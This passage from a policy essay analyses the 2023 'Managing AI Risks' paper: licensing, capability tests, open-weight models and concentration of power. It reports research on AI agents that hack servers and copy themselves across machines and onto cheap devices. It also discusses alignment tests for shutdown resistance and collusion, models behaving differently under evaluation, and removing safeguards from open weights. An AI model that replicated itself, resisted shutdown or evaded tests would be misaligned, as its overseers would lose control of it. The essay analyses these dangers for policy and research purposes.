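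Registration requires a developer to tell a public office which models it has built or is building. Incident reporting requires it to tell officials when something goes wrong, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting this duty to accidents above a certain severity. Both depend on managers telling the truth. Whistleblower protection guards against managers who don't by shielding employees who give safety-critical information to the authorities.

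Supercomputer monitoring means that officials track who is using very large amounts of computing power. Frontier models have needed far more computation than other software, so a government can look for large training runs without knowing what each developer intends. Anderljung and colleagues mention a possible starting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, perhaps more than any developer had used on a model by mid-2023. They also warn that better data and algorithms can produce leading performance with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss more over time.

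Collecting all this information also creates a risk, because a registry with technical details of every frontier model would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Anderljung and colleagues advise regulators to collect only what they clearly need and show it to few people.

### Three capabilities to test for

Regulators would also get access to advanced systems before deployment so they could run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do specified harmful things. Bengio and colleagues name three such capabilities: replicating autonomously, breaking into computer systems, and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

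The test for pathogens mainly addresses misuse. A terrorist already has the motive but usually lacks the expertise, which a model might supply. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes the relevant ability as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, or assembling one with human help.

The test for self-replication mainly addresses loss of control, because switching off one copy of a system achieves little if others are running elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues use a broader term, self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of a local environment, earning money, buying cloud computing and running many other AI systems. Hacking contributes to both dangers, as the Zero Energy results showed.

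These assignments have exceptions. A criminal could release a self-copying agent on purpose, as people have long done with computer worms, and the October paper raises the possibility of AI systems threatening people with biological weapons. But the division is still useful, and testers use a similar one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats cyber skills, autonomy, and chemistry and biology as separate domains, and puts self-replication under autonomy.

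A capability test is better evidence about misuse than about loss of control. A terrorist already intends harm, so testers only need to know whether the model can help. For loss of control, they also need to know whether the model would turn its abilities against its operators. Shevlane and colleagues propose separate "alignment evaluations" for this, which look for behaviour such as resisting shutdown, pursuing long-term goals that nobody set, or colluding with other AI systems. Bengio co-wrote that proposal five months before the October paper, which nonetheless recommends that regulators test only for capabilities.

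The omission has a reasonable defence. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Under this rule, a capability test is enough to justify caution about both dangers. But it is not enough to establish when it is safe to relax, because a very capable model might also be very well behaved.

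The timing of the tests is another weakness. Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers often use a model internally and show it to small groups of testers before releasing it widely, and that thieves may steal it during that period. A dangerous agent could also escape then. Tests that begin shortly before deployment are therefore much better suited to misuse by the general public than to theft or escape.

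### Standards, liability and the strongest controls

Capability-based safety standards become stricter as a model becomes able to do more harm. Bengio and colleagues do not say what the standards should require. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers should, at a minimum, assess the risks of each model, let outside experts examine it, follow a fixed procedure for deciding on release based on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. The decision could range from unrestricted release to no release. A regulator could publicly name companies that break the standards, fine them or bar them from the market.

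Liability makes a developer or owner legally responsible for harm its system causes. Bengio and colleagues limit it to harms that a company could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Such liability suits ordinary misuse, because a company that releases a skilled hacking model without safeguards can easily foresee fraud. It is less suited to catastrophes. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, explains that the damage may exceed what any company can pay and that some disasters could disrupt the legal system itself. If a moderate disaster would bankrupt a company, liability gives it no additional financial reason to prevent a larger one.

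"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" recommends licensing, pauses, access controls and the highest level of security only for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as a model that could circumvent human control. All these measures also reduce misuse, but the example suggests that loss of control was the main reason for including them. Governments would keep the measures in force until adequate protections were ready.

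Licensing requires developers to get a government's permission in advance. Anderljung and colleagues compare it with the rules for aviation, power generation, medicines and banking. They distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop it at all. Bengio and colleagues ask for the stricter kind, a development licence. Only that kind could prevent harm from a model that is stolen before release or that its owner never intends to release. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the systems of 2023, and TIME reported that some developers warned licensing would favour large companies.

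Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers delay or interrupt a training run when evaluations give sufficiently worrying results. Such a pause in development can keep a more dangerous model from being built, but it does not affect a model that criminals already have.

Access controls limit who can use a model or reach its parameters, often called weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its defence against misuse on blocking access, by securing the weights, training the model to behave less dangerously and adding safeguards to the deployed system. Information security is essential to this, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing. That is why Bengio and colleagues ask for security that can withstand hackers working for a state. The same security could help prevent a model from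 copying its own weights elsewhere, but defences against outsiders would not be enough, because a model that already works inside a company's network is like a dishonest employee.

Finally, Bengio and colleagues want companies to make if-then commitments while governments prepare their rules. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take specific safety measures if its model shows a specific dangerous capability. For instance, a company might promise not to release a model that helps amateurs make pathogens until outside experts have tested its safeguards. They want the promises to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, though companies would still decide what level of capability triggers the measures.

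### Dangers without a remedy of their own

Bengio and colleagues name surveillance, global inequity and "a few powerful actors" among the dangers but propose almost nothing aimed directly at them. They say that AI could bring great benefits if "distributed fairly", without saying who would distribute them or how. The one-third budget covers "ethical use" as well as safety. They expect investment in governance and safety to "bear fruit on multiple fronts", and cite a Center for AI Safety document on policies for present and future harms.

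These are hopes more than remedies. The October paper contains no competition policy, such as limits on mergers between AI companies or a duty to give rivals access to computing power. It also has no scheme for sharing the benefits, such as a tax on AI profits, and no limits on what governments may do with AI, even in warfare and surveillance.

This is partly because most of the governance measures apply to the model, and concentrated power is not a property of a model. Shevlane and colleagues met the same difficulty. They count widespread disempowerment of the public as an extreme risk, but exclude "structural risks", which depend especially on social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Their nine dangerous capabilities include political strategy and persuasion, which would help anyone trying to gain power, but the October paper's three examples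 of dangerous capabilities include neither.

The focus on frontier systems also contributes to the gap. A government can watch a city with face recognition software that is smaller and more predictable than a frontier model. The authors presumably had start-ups and universities in mind when they asked for light rules for small, predictable models, but their wording doesn't exclude a company that supplies the police.

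Bengio and colleagues insist that addressing present harms and preparing for future ones is "not a question of either/or", but their list of measures is much more one-sided than this suggests. It may be unfair to expect a complete programme from such a short paper, particularly since it came with a policy supplement. Anderljung and colleagues also say explicitly that frontier regulation should be only one part of a broader set of policies.

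The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* also includes concentration of power and worsening inequality among ten priority risks, but the policy priorities in its summary would do little to spread power or income. Those priorities are clearer liability rules, "red lines", investment in safety and adequate risk management, all of which resemble measures in the October paper.

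### A criminal group with a frontier model

Three imagined cases show how the measures would work together. In the first, a criminal group wants to use the newest frontier model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms.

Many of the measures would help against criminals who use a model for hacking. Nearly all of them work through the developer, since regulators cannot expect criminals to apply for licences. Regulators who tested the model before release would find that it was good at hacking, and the safety standard would then require the developer to add safeguards. Under access controls, the developer might have to check customers' identities or reserve the most dangerous functions for security firms. Research on robustness would make the safeguards harder to evade. If the criminals succeeded anyway, an incident report could help officials warn other developers about the method.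 The threat of liability would give the developer a reason to look for such abuse.

This protection also hinders the hospitals' own security staff, who need the same hacking skills to find weaknesses before the criminals do. Anderljung and colleagues observe that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of a model also hinder good ones.

The protection also fails if the group obtains the weights. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Once criminals have the weights, no company controls their access to the model, so customer checks and reporting are useless. The October paper does not mention open-weight models. Its security measures would make theft harder, and its access controls would presumably rule out open release of exceptionally capable systems. Neither would stop another developer,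 perhaps in another country, from matching the model and releasing its own version. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that others commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. By 2026, the gap in cyber abilities had shrunk to months.

### A government that watches its citizens

In the second case, a government uses a frontier model to read its citizens' messages, track them across camera networks and list likely protesters. If that government is also the regulator, the paper's recommendations offer very little protection.

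The model would probably pass its tests, because ordinary customers want it to read, translate and summarise, and surveillance is not one of the three capabilities that the paper names. Anderljung and colleagues explain that this kind of harm is hard to test for because whether an action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see when they build the model.

The other measures depend on officials who would have to act against their own government. That government would write the safety standards and decide whether to enforce them. A whistleblower at the developer would have legal protection, but would be reporting the programme to the authorities that run it. Liability might work in a country with independent courts. However, Bengio and colleagues would apply it to developers and owners, and do not say whether a state that only uses a model would be liable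 for the results.

Companies could in principle include surveillance in their if-then commitments and refuse to serve customers who use AI for it. But the commitments in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" are about what a model can do, and this problem concerns who is using it. An international agreement could also restrict surveillance, but the paper proposes agreements to slow the race between countries, and these might not include rules on domestic policing.

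The programme works better against a foreign government. Regulators in the developer's home country could use access controls to keep the model from that government, and strong information security would make it harder for that government's hackers to steal the weights. This is the best reason for saying that the October paper offers some protection against state misuse, but it applies only to governments that cannot build a suitable model themselves or download one.

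### An agent that copies itself

The third case is an agent that spreads from computer to computer without permission. Evidence about this danger has changed more since October 2023 than evidence about almost any other in the paper.

AISI's RepliBench, a set of 86 test tasks, divides the ability to self-replicate into four parts: obtaining resources, taking the model's weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. In 2025 the institute found that five frontier models were not yet a credible threat but could do many of the component tasks. In May 2026 Palisade Research demonstrated much more of the sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which describes agents that broke into a vulnerable server, installed a working copy of a model and left that copy to attack the next target. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in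 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than a year later, succeeded in 81%. One agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B passed through four machines on three continents after a single prompt.

The experiment's 81% measures hacking and installation skills under easy conditions, and does not show that a model can escape from its developer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen's. The targets also had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack.

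The October paper's measures suit a closed frontier model well. Tests would reveal an ability to self-replicate, and a regulator could then refuse a licence or order a pause. Strong information security would make the weights harder to steal, and stealing them is the step that the closed models Palisade tested could not perform. Research on oversight might reveal that a model was likely to try to replicate itself.

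Many of these measures fail for an agent built on a model like Qwen3.6-27B. The model's weights are already public, so security against theft doesn't help. The model is also far from being one of the "small number of most powerful AI systems" that Bengio and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on. Their rule for lighter treatment covers models that are both small and predictable, and the Palisade results suggest that regulators should not assume a model is predictable because it is small.

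Supercomputer monitoring might still help if the copies needed a data centre to run, but *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they would. In experiments at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman have in mind cheap devices such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to become capable enough to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Such an agent might take days to double its numbers, which is slow for a computer worm, but officials monitoring supercomputers would not notice it.

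The October paper offers little for dealing with an agent that has already spread. Incident reports could give an early warning, but a licence or a pause would come too late, and liability requires a developer or owner whom a court can identify. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies existed elsewhere. If there were copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, as in the Qwen run, officials in all four countries would have to act together. Bengio and colleagues propose international agreements that could provide for a joint shutdown, but they had the race between countries in mind and do not discuss one.

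### What the authors changed later

The November 2023 revision dealt with some of these weaknesses by adding "inclusive AI development" to the research areas, meaning methods for reducing bias and accounting for the values of the many groups that AI affects. This was the first research area aimed directly at social injustice. It could make AI systems fairer to their users, though it would not change who owns the systems.

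"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" also said that governments should be ready to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems "in key societal roles". This was more important for loss of control, because it was the first specific restriction on people voluntarily handing influence to AI. A government could, for example, require a human judge or commander to make certain decisions even when a machine was cheaper. The measure limits what people may delegate to AI, so it does not protect against a person who keeps the decisions and uses AI to enforce them.

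Another addition placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their plans were safe. Under the October text, regulators would have had to discover that a model was dangerous. The change helps with misuse, but it helps more with loss of control, where a clean test result may only mean that the testers missed something. The revision also replaced "pause" with "halt" and extended the power to cover deployment as well as development. The extension matters more than the new verb because it would let a government withdraw a finished model from use, which it would need to do if criminals were exploiting the model through the developer's own service.

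The May 2024 *Science* version made the safety case the procedure for meeting the burden of proof. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and claims that others can test, that a system will stay within acceptable limits of risk. Manufacturers already prepare them in aviation, medical devices and defence software. The authors made this change because they had become more pessimistic about testing. They wrote that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", because a model may do better in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. They also called for research on evaluating alignment, a subject missing from the October paper, and warned that advanced systems might behave differently when under evaluation.

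The *Science* version also includes research on resilience, meaning tools to detect and defend against large influence campaigns, biological threats and cyberattacks that involve AI. Resilience mainly answers misuse, and it is the addition most relevant to the leaked model in the first case, because a hospital with better defences is safer whoever has the weights. It would also help against a self-copying agent. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2023, giving the example of companies that make DNA to order checking for dangerous sequences. According to the *Science* version, resilience is unlikely to be sufficient for long, because AI systems would eventually be able to get around human-made defences.

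Automatic triggers were a response to disagreement about how fast AI would progress. Governments would agree in advance on requirements that take effect when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and that relax if progress is slow. People could vote for such a law whether they expect dangerous systems in two years or in thirty. Triggers can address misuse or loss of control, depending on the milestones. They are the government equivalent of the companies' if-then commitments, except that a company could not withdraw from them when a competitor moved ahead.

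The *Science* version also closed smaller gaps. It would give external auditors access to a model's inner workings from the start of development, which addresses the objection that tests just before deployment come too late. It would extend liability to harms that foreseeably result from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour the developer cannot predict, so a company could not avoid liability for such harms by saying that it had not expected its agent's behaviour. It also added large-scale persuasion and the development of weapons, including autonomous ones, to the list of capabilities to test for.

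Of these additions, only persuasion has an obvious connection to concentrated power, since a government or a dominant company would value a model that could change the opinions of millions of people. The authors also complained that existing rules often excluded military AI, but they did not propose a rule for military or police use. The *Science* version still has no competition policy or scheme for sharing the benefits of AI.

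## The objection that the remedies would concentrate power

The October paper has no competition policy, but some critics of AI safety rules raised a more serious objection, that measures against misuse and loss of control would themselves concentrate power, because many of them work by letting only a few organizations control the most capable models. On this view, a government that followed the paper's joint agenda would protect people from criminals and uncontrolled AI systems by making a few companies, or itself, more powerful.

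### LeCun, Ng and Hinton

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. On 29 October 2023, five days after the paper's release, the physicist Max Tegmark told him on X that nobody could refute the arguments of Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others about existential risk with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". In a reply reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones lobbying, and accused them of attempting "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the companies it should restrain. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun thought most academics supported open AI research and named Hinton, Bengio and Russell as notable exceptions.

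LeCun expected AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge and culture, so whoever controlled them would control people's "entire digital diet". He predicted that if governments regulated open-source AI out of existence, that control would fall to a few companies on the US West Coast and in China. Tangermann quotes him in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* as saying that everyone should be able to contribute to AI platforms.

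In posts collected on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, LeCun accepted rules for products but rejected rules for research and development, especially limits based on computing power. He cited, among other examples, an old export control on computers that could perform more than a billion calculations a second, a limit that Sony's PlayStation 2 games console exceeded when it was released in 2000. The example is good evidence that fixed thresholds become outdated, though governments can also raise them.

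Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, was blunter. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists could use this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Business Insider reported his warning that fear of extinction could lead to licensing, which risked crushing innovation. In November, Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that he was taking the same message to business and government leaders at two meetings in San Francisco.

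Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, and called this a "datapoint" that did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory". LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open models to protect their business, as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported.

Hinton's departure from Google is good evidence that he was sincere, but not evidence about the companies' motives. It also doesn't rebut LeCun's argument, because LeCun had already granted Hinton's good faith by using the word "inadvertently". VentureBeat quotes LeCun as saying that some technology leaders were also "genuinely worried", though he thought them wrong. Hinton's break with the industry was also less sharp than his reply might suggest. When he resigned, he denied that he was leaving to criticise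 Google and said the company had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

LeCun's employer, Meta, had an interest too. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its open models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, like Android on phones, and to earn money from services built around them. It added that a researcher of LeCun's standing could choose his employer, so his views were probably his own. Motives are weak evidence of a rule's effects, because a rule can favour large companies even if everyone who proposed it was sincere.

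LeCun was replying to Tegmark, not reviewing the October paper. Bengio and colleagues did not propose banning open models, but their development licences would regulate research and development. LeCun's objection therefore applies to the strictest part of their programme but not to most of the rest.

### How safety rules could favour a few companies

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had published a detailed case against licensing four months earlier, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued against what they called non-proliferation, the policy of letting only approved organisations build the most capable models. They said that governments could not enforce the policy and that trying to do so would increase concentration.

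The remedies could concentrate power partly because some compliance costs are fixed. If a licence required $20 million of testing, legal work and security from every developer, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. These figures are invented, but any cost that does not shrink with the size of the company takes a larger share of a smaller developer's budget.

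Restricted access also forces companies that aren't allowed to build or download a capable model to rent one, often from a competitor. The supplier sets the price and can change the terms. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that a few large firms already stood to profit from AI by adding it to their own products, selling access to it or selling the chips.

Fewer independent people would be able to check the models. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that if only a few companies have the expertise to build leading models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. An outsider who has a model's weights can examine its inner workings, retrain it and publish the results without asking permission, while a customer of a closed service sees only its answers.

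Dependence on a few models also creates shared vulnerabilities. In 2023 thousands of applications already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so an attacker who found a weakness in that model could exploit it in all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan later compared this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Shared errors can be as harmful as security flaws. If every employer screens applications with the same model, a candidate whom the model wrongly rates as unsuitable is rejected everywhere, whereas employers judging independently might have reached different decisions.

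Kapoor and Narayanan also feared political effects. The few companies whose chatbots most people used would decide which opinions a chatbot could express, and could influence users' attitudes on a huge scale. Those companies would also carry more weight in debates about their own regulation, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who lacked expertise.

Governments could gain power as well. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that real enforcement would mean restricting open-weight models and giving officials continuing authority over which models anyone may release. They gave the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as an early example of such control. A licensing office could use the same authority to block a dangerous model or to punish a company that had displeased the government.

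Many people outside the large companies shared at least some of these worries. In the week of the Bletchley Park summit, the software organisation Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually collected 1,821 signatures. The signatories included LeCun, Ng and Narayanan, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa and two researchers at Mila, Bengio's institute. The statement concedes that malicious people can abuse open models, but argues that they can abuse proprietary ones too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It calls the belief that only tight, proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

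Bengio and colleagues had not expressed that belief. They wanted outside scrutiny and government access to models. The signatories disagreed about how developers should release open models, so the statement is better evidence that they opposed closed AI than that they supported any particular alternative. Some worked for companies with a commercial stake in openness, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face.

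Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, published the following week, was more specific, calling for governments to enforce competition law and act early against monopolies. It cited Google's purchase of DeepMind and the investments by Google, Amazon and Microsoft in Anthropic or OpenAI. This remedy is compatible with licensing, because a government could license the largest developers and also stop them from buying rivals.

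### The authors' replies

Bengio and Russell had answered an earlier version of the objection on the day the paper came out. Bengio told TIME that it was a "completely false argument" to say licensing would favour large companies, because the burden would fall only on those building the largest and most capable models. He was more worried that companies would influence the legislation and make it too weak. Russell called the idea that large AI companies were cynically seeking regulation to exclude small ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants open each year.

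Bengio's reply deals well with the cost of compliance, at least at first. A start-up that adapts an existing model would need no licence, and a company that can pay for a billion-dollar supercomputer can also pay for lawyers and tests. But training has become cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that the developers of Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, could have trained it for under $1 million. If a licence depends on a fixed level of capability, smaller developers will need one as training costs fall. A government could keep raising the level, but that would let more people build systems it once considered too dangerous to leave unlicensed.

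Russell's comparison is weaker. It shows that many new businesses can open under regulation, but a cafe is cheap to open. Large airliners are a closer parallel, since a few manufacturers build them under strict safety rules. Even there, the rules only partly explain why there are so few manufacturers, because designing an airliner costs billions before any safety inspection. The same is probably true of frontier AI, where the price of computing power already excludes nearly everybody. That supports Bengio's view that a licence would add little to the existing barrier, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a lower barrier.

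The critics' claim that licensing is unenforceable is also in tension with their claim that it stifles competition. A rule that anyone can ignore would not protect incumbents, and a rule enforced well enough to keep rivals out would also stop at least some dangerous developers. Both claims can be true only in special cases. Law-abiding start-ups might obey the rule while criminals and foreign governments ignore it, so that licensing restricts competition without stopping those dangerous developers. Or the rule might work for a time and then fail. Kapoor and Narayanan partly had this second case in mind, since they thought licensing could "at most, buy a few years", but then it would also protect incumbents for only a few years.

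A month before the October paper, one of its authors had conceded a large part of the objection. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*), Bengio (2023) wrote that licensing and restrictions on open-source distribution could harm democracy by allowing power to concentrate. If only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous systems, those who control them "may wield dangerously excessive power". This is consistent with his dismissive remark to TIME, which rejected a different claim, that licensing would burden small firms.

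This concern matters most in an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize or keep control of a state. The group would depend less on soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help, an advantage Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw for totalitarian governments. Bengio warns that governments could use automated surveillance, policing and weapons to strengthen their hold on power. He also considers a democracy that leads the world in AI and then loses its democratic institutions, leaving its new rulers with systems that nobody else can match. He gives no example of an AI-enabled coup, so the argument is based on incentives and on the long record of democracies that became dictatorships.

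When the danger is concentration of power, exclusive access to AI is itself the problem. A regulator may license a responsible company without knowing who will control that company, or the government that oversees it, five years later. Wider access would be only a partial defence, because citizens with a downloaded model would still lack the army's drones, the police's cameras and the state's data centres.

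Bengio's solution was a network of laboratories in several democracies that would develop AI systems to defend humanity against rogue ones. The laboratories would be independent non-profit organisations, funded mostly by governments. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. If one country became a dictatorship, or one laboratory accidentally created a rogue system, the others could respond with comparable AI. The laboratories would share any discoveries that had safe and beneficial uses with universities and companies.

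The October paper omits this proposal, which addresses concentration of power more directly than anything in the paper but has serious difficulties. Bengio wanted the laboratories to keep their defensive methods and any advances in AI capabilities secret, so that criminals and rogue systems could not learn from them. Outsiders would therefore have to trust a small group of people with very powerful systems, the arrangement LeCun and Mozilla objected to. The network would also consist of democracies. Bengio wanted to link it to a global body and share some safety methods with every country, but China might still reasonably see a secret programme to build superior AI as a threat. The October paper, which had four authors in China, could hardly have adopted the plan unchanged.

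### Does wider access spread power or harm?

Much of the dispute depends on whether wider access to powerful models spreads power more than it spreads the means of harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the answer depends on what AI becomes. Defending against a superintelligence that might escape control would mean centralizing control over the technology, which concentrates power. If the threat is instead people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation, the defense would be to spread power and resources, often by making capable models more widely available. They call this tension "inescapable". If they are right, Bengio and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that AI risks often share solutions, because some remedies for one danger make another worse.

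Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, so they favour the second defence. They recommend resilience against harm from any source, not only the AI-assisted attacks that the *Science* version addressed. They admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course. A weakness of this advice is that a government that changed course could restrict only later models.

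*AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the premise of *AI as Normal Technology* but accepts that its policy conclusions may be correct, on the grounds that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

There is now good evidence that open models spread economic power. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and good. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of its requests from the United States, measured by the amount of text processed. OpenRouter's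 customers may not be typical, but the figure also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the holiday rental firm Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered only "limited flexibility". Such companies can leave a supplier that raises its prices or changes its terms, which makes them more independent.

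Cursor also shows the limits of openness. Its developers built their own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In August 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor at an implied value of $60 billion, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported. The open model had lowered Cursor's cost of entering the market, but only competition policy could have kept the company independent.

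Few organisations can afford to train open models, so control over their supply remains concentrated. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep the models it had already downloaded, but it would fall behind without newer ones. LeCun had expected West Coast and Chinese companies to dominate if governments suppressed open-source AI. Open-source AI survived, but the committees found no American open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance.

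The committees regard this dependence as a threat, but they want a national programme to build American open models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. They evidently consider open weights a source of power that the United States should have.

Open models have also made harmful tools more widely available. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of hacking frameworks, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of access to AI services. Open models help governments as well as criminals. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK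 firms* reports that the agency has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open-source models for intelligence work, which spares them from building their own.

The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks in late September and early October on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing computer security, powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The committees also report that an American AI developer tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, in September. The model could build complete cyberattack programs on its own at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of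 computing.

The committees were arguing against Chinese models, and the American developer competes with Zhipu. Still, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified the same model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattack. The means of harm are spreading quickly.

The harm that a restriction on open models would have prevented is harder to estimate. The British agency mentioned both open models and illegal resellers, which can also supply access to closed models, but did not say what share of the attacks involved each. It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that the AI agents' tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on defence. But AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which can matter as much to a poorly defended hospital as a new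 technique would.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to benefit from openness as well. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Their makers gave them away, and they became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. When viral malware first spread, teenagers could take down major shopping sites and search engines, and schools, hospitals and power grids may suffer similarly now.

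By 2026 the two sides agreed more on practical measures than their 2023 dispute suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run", and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks, all of which the October paper recommends. The two sides still disagree about licensing, mandatory access controls and the surveillance of computing power needed to enforce them.

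On those measures, the length of the gap between closed and open models matters more than either side acknowledged in 2023. A restriction protects people until others match the restricted model, and it gives the model's owner exclusive power for the same period. If the gap is the four to seven months that AISI measured, licensing will neither protect the public for long nor create a lasting monopoly. If governments extended the gap to five years, they would gain far more protection from criminals but run a far greater risk of abuse by the licence holder. They would then need something like Bengio's independent laboratories, or at least strong competition law, in place before they restricted access.

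A short delay is most useful against hacking, because software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks of learning about it. But somebody has to pay for the repairs in schools, hospitals and small businesses. According to ITPro, Britain has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. In the United States, Kapoor and Narayanan had not yet seen concrete federal action even on the measures that both camps supported.

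## The objection that extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Human-rights groups, trade unions and AI ethics researchers objected that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and let the companies responsible pose as humanity's guardians. Unlike LeCun and Ng, most of these critics wanted more regulation.

### The critics and their targets

The objection was already familiar when the October paper appeared. Sarah Myers West, managing director of a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, made it about the March 2023 pause letter. In remarks quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*, she said the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She was more worried about Google and Microsoft dominating the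 market, creative workers losing their jobs and companies exaggerating what their products could do.

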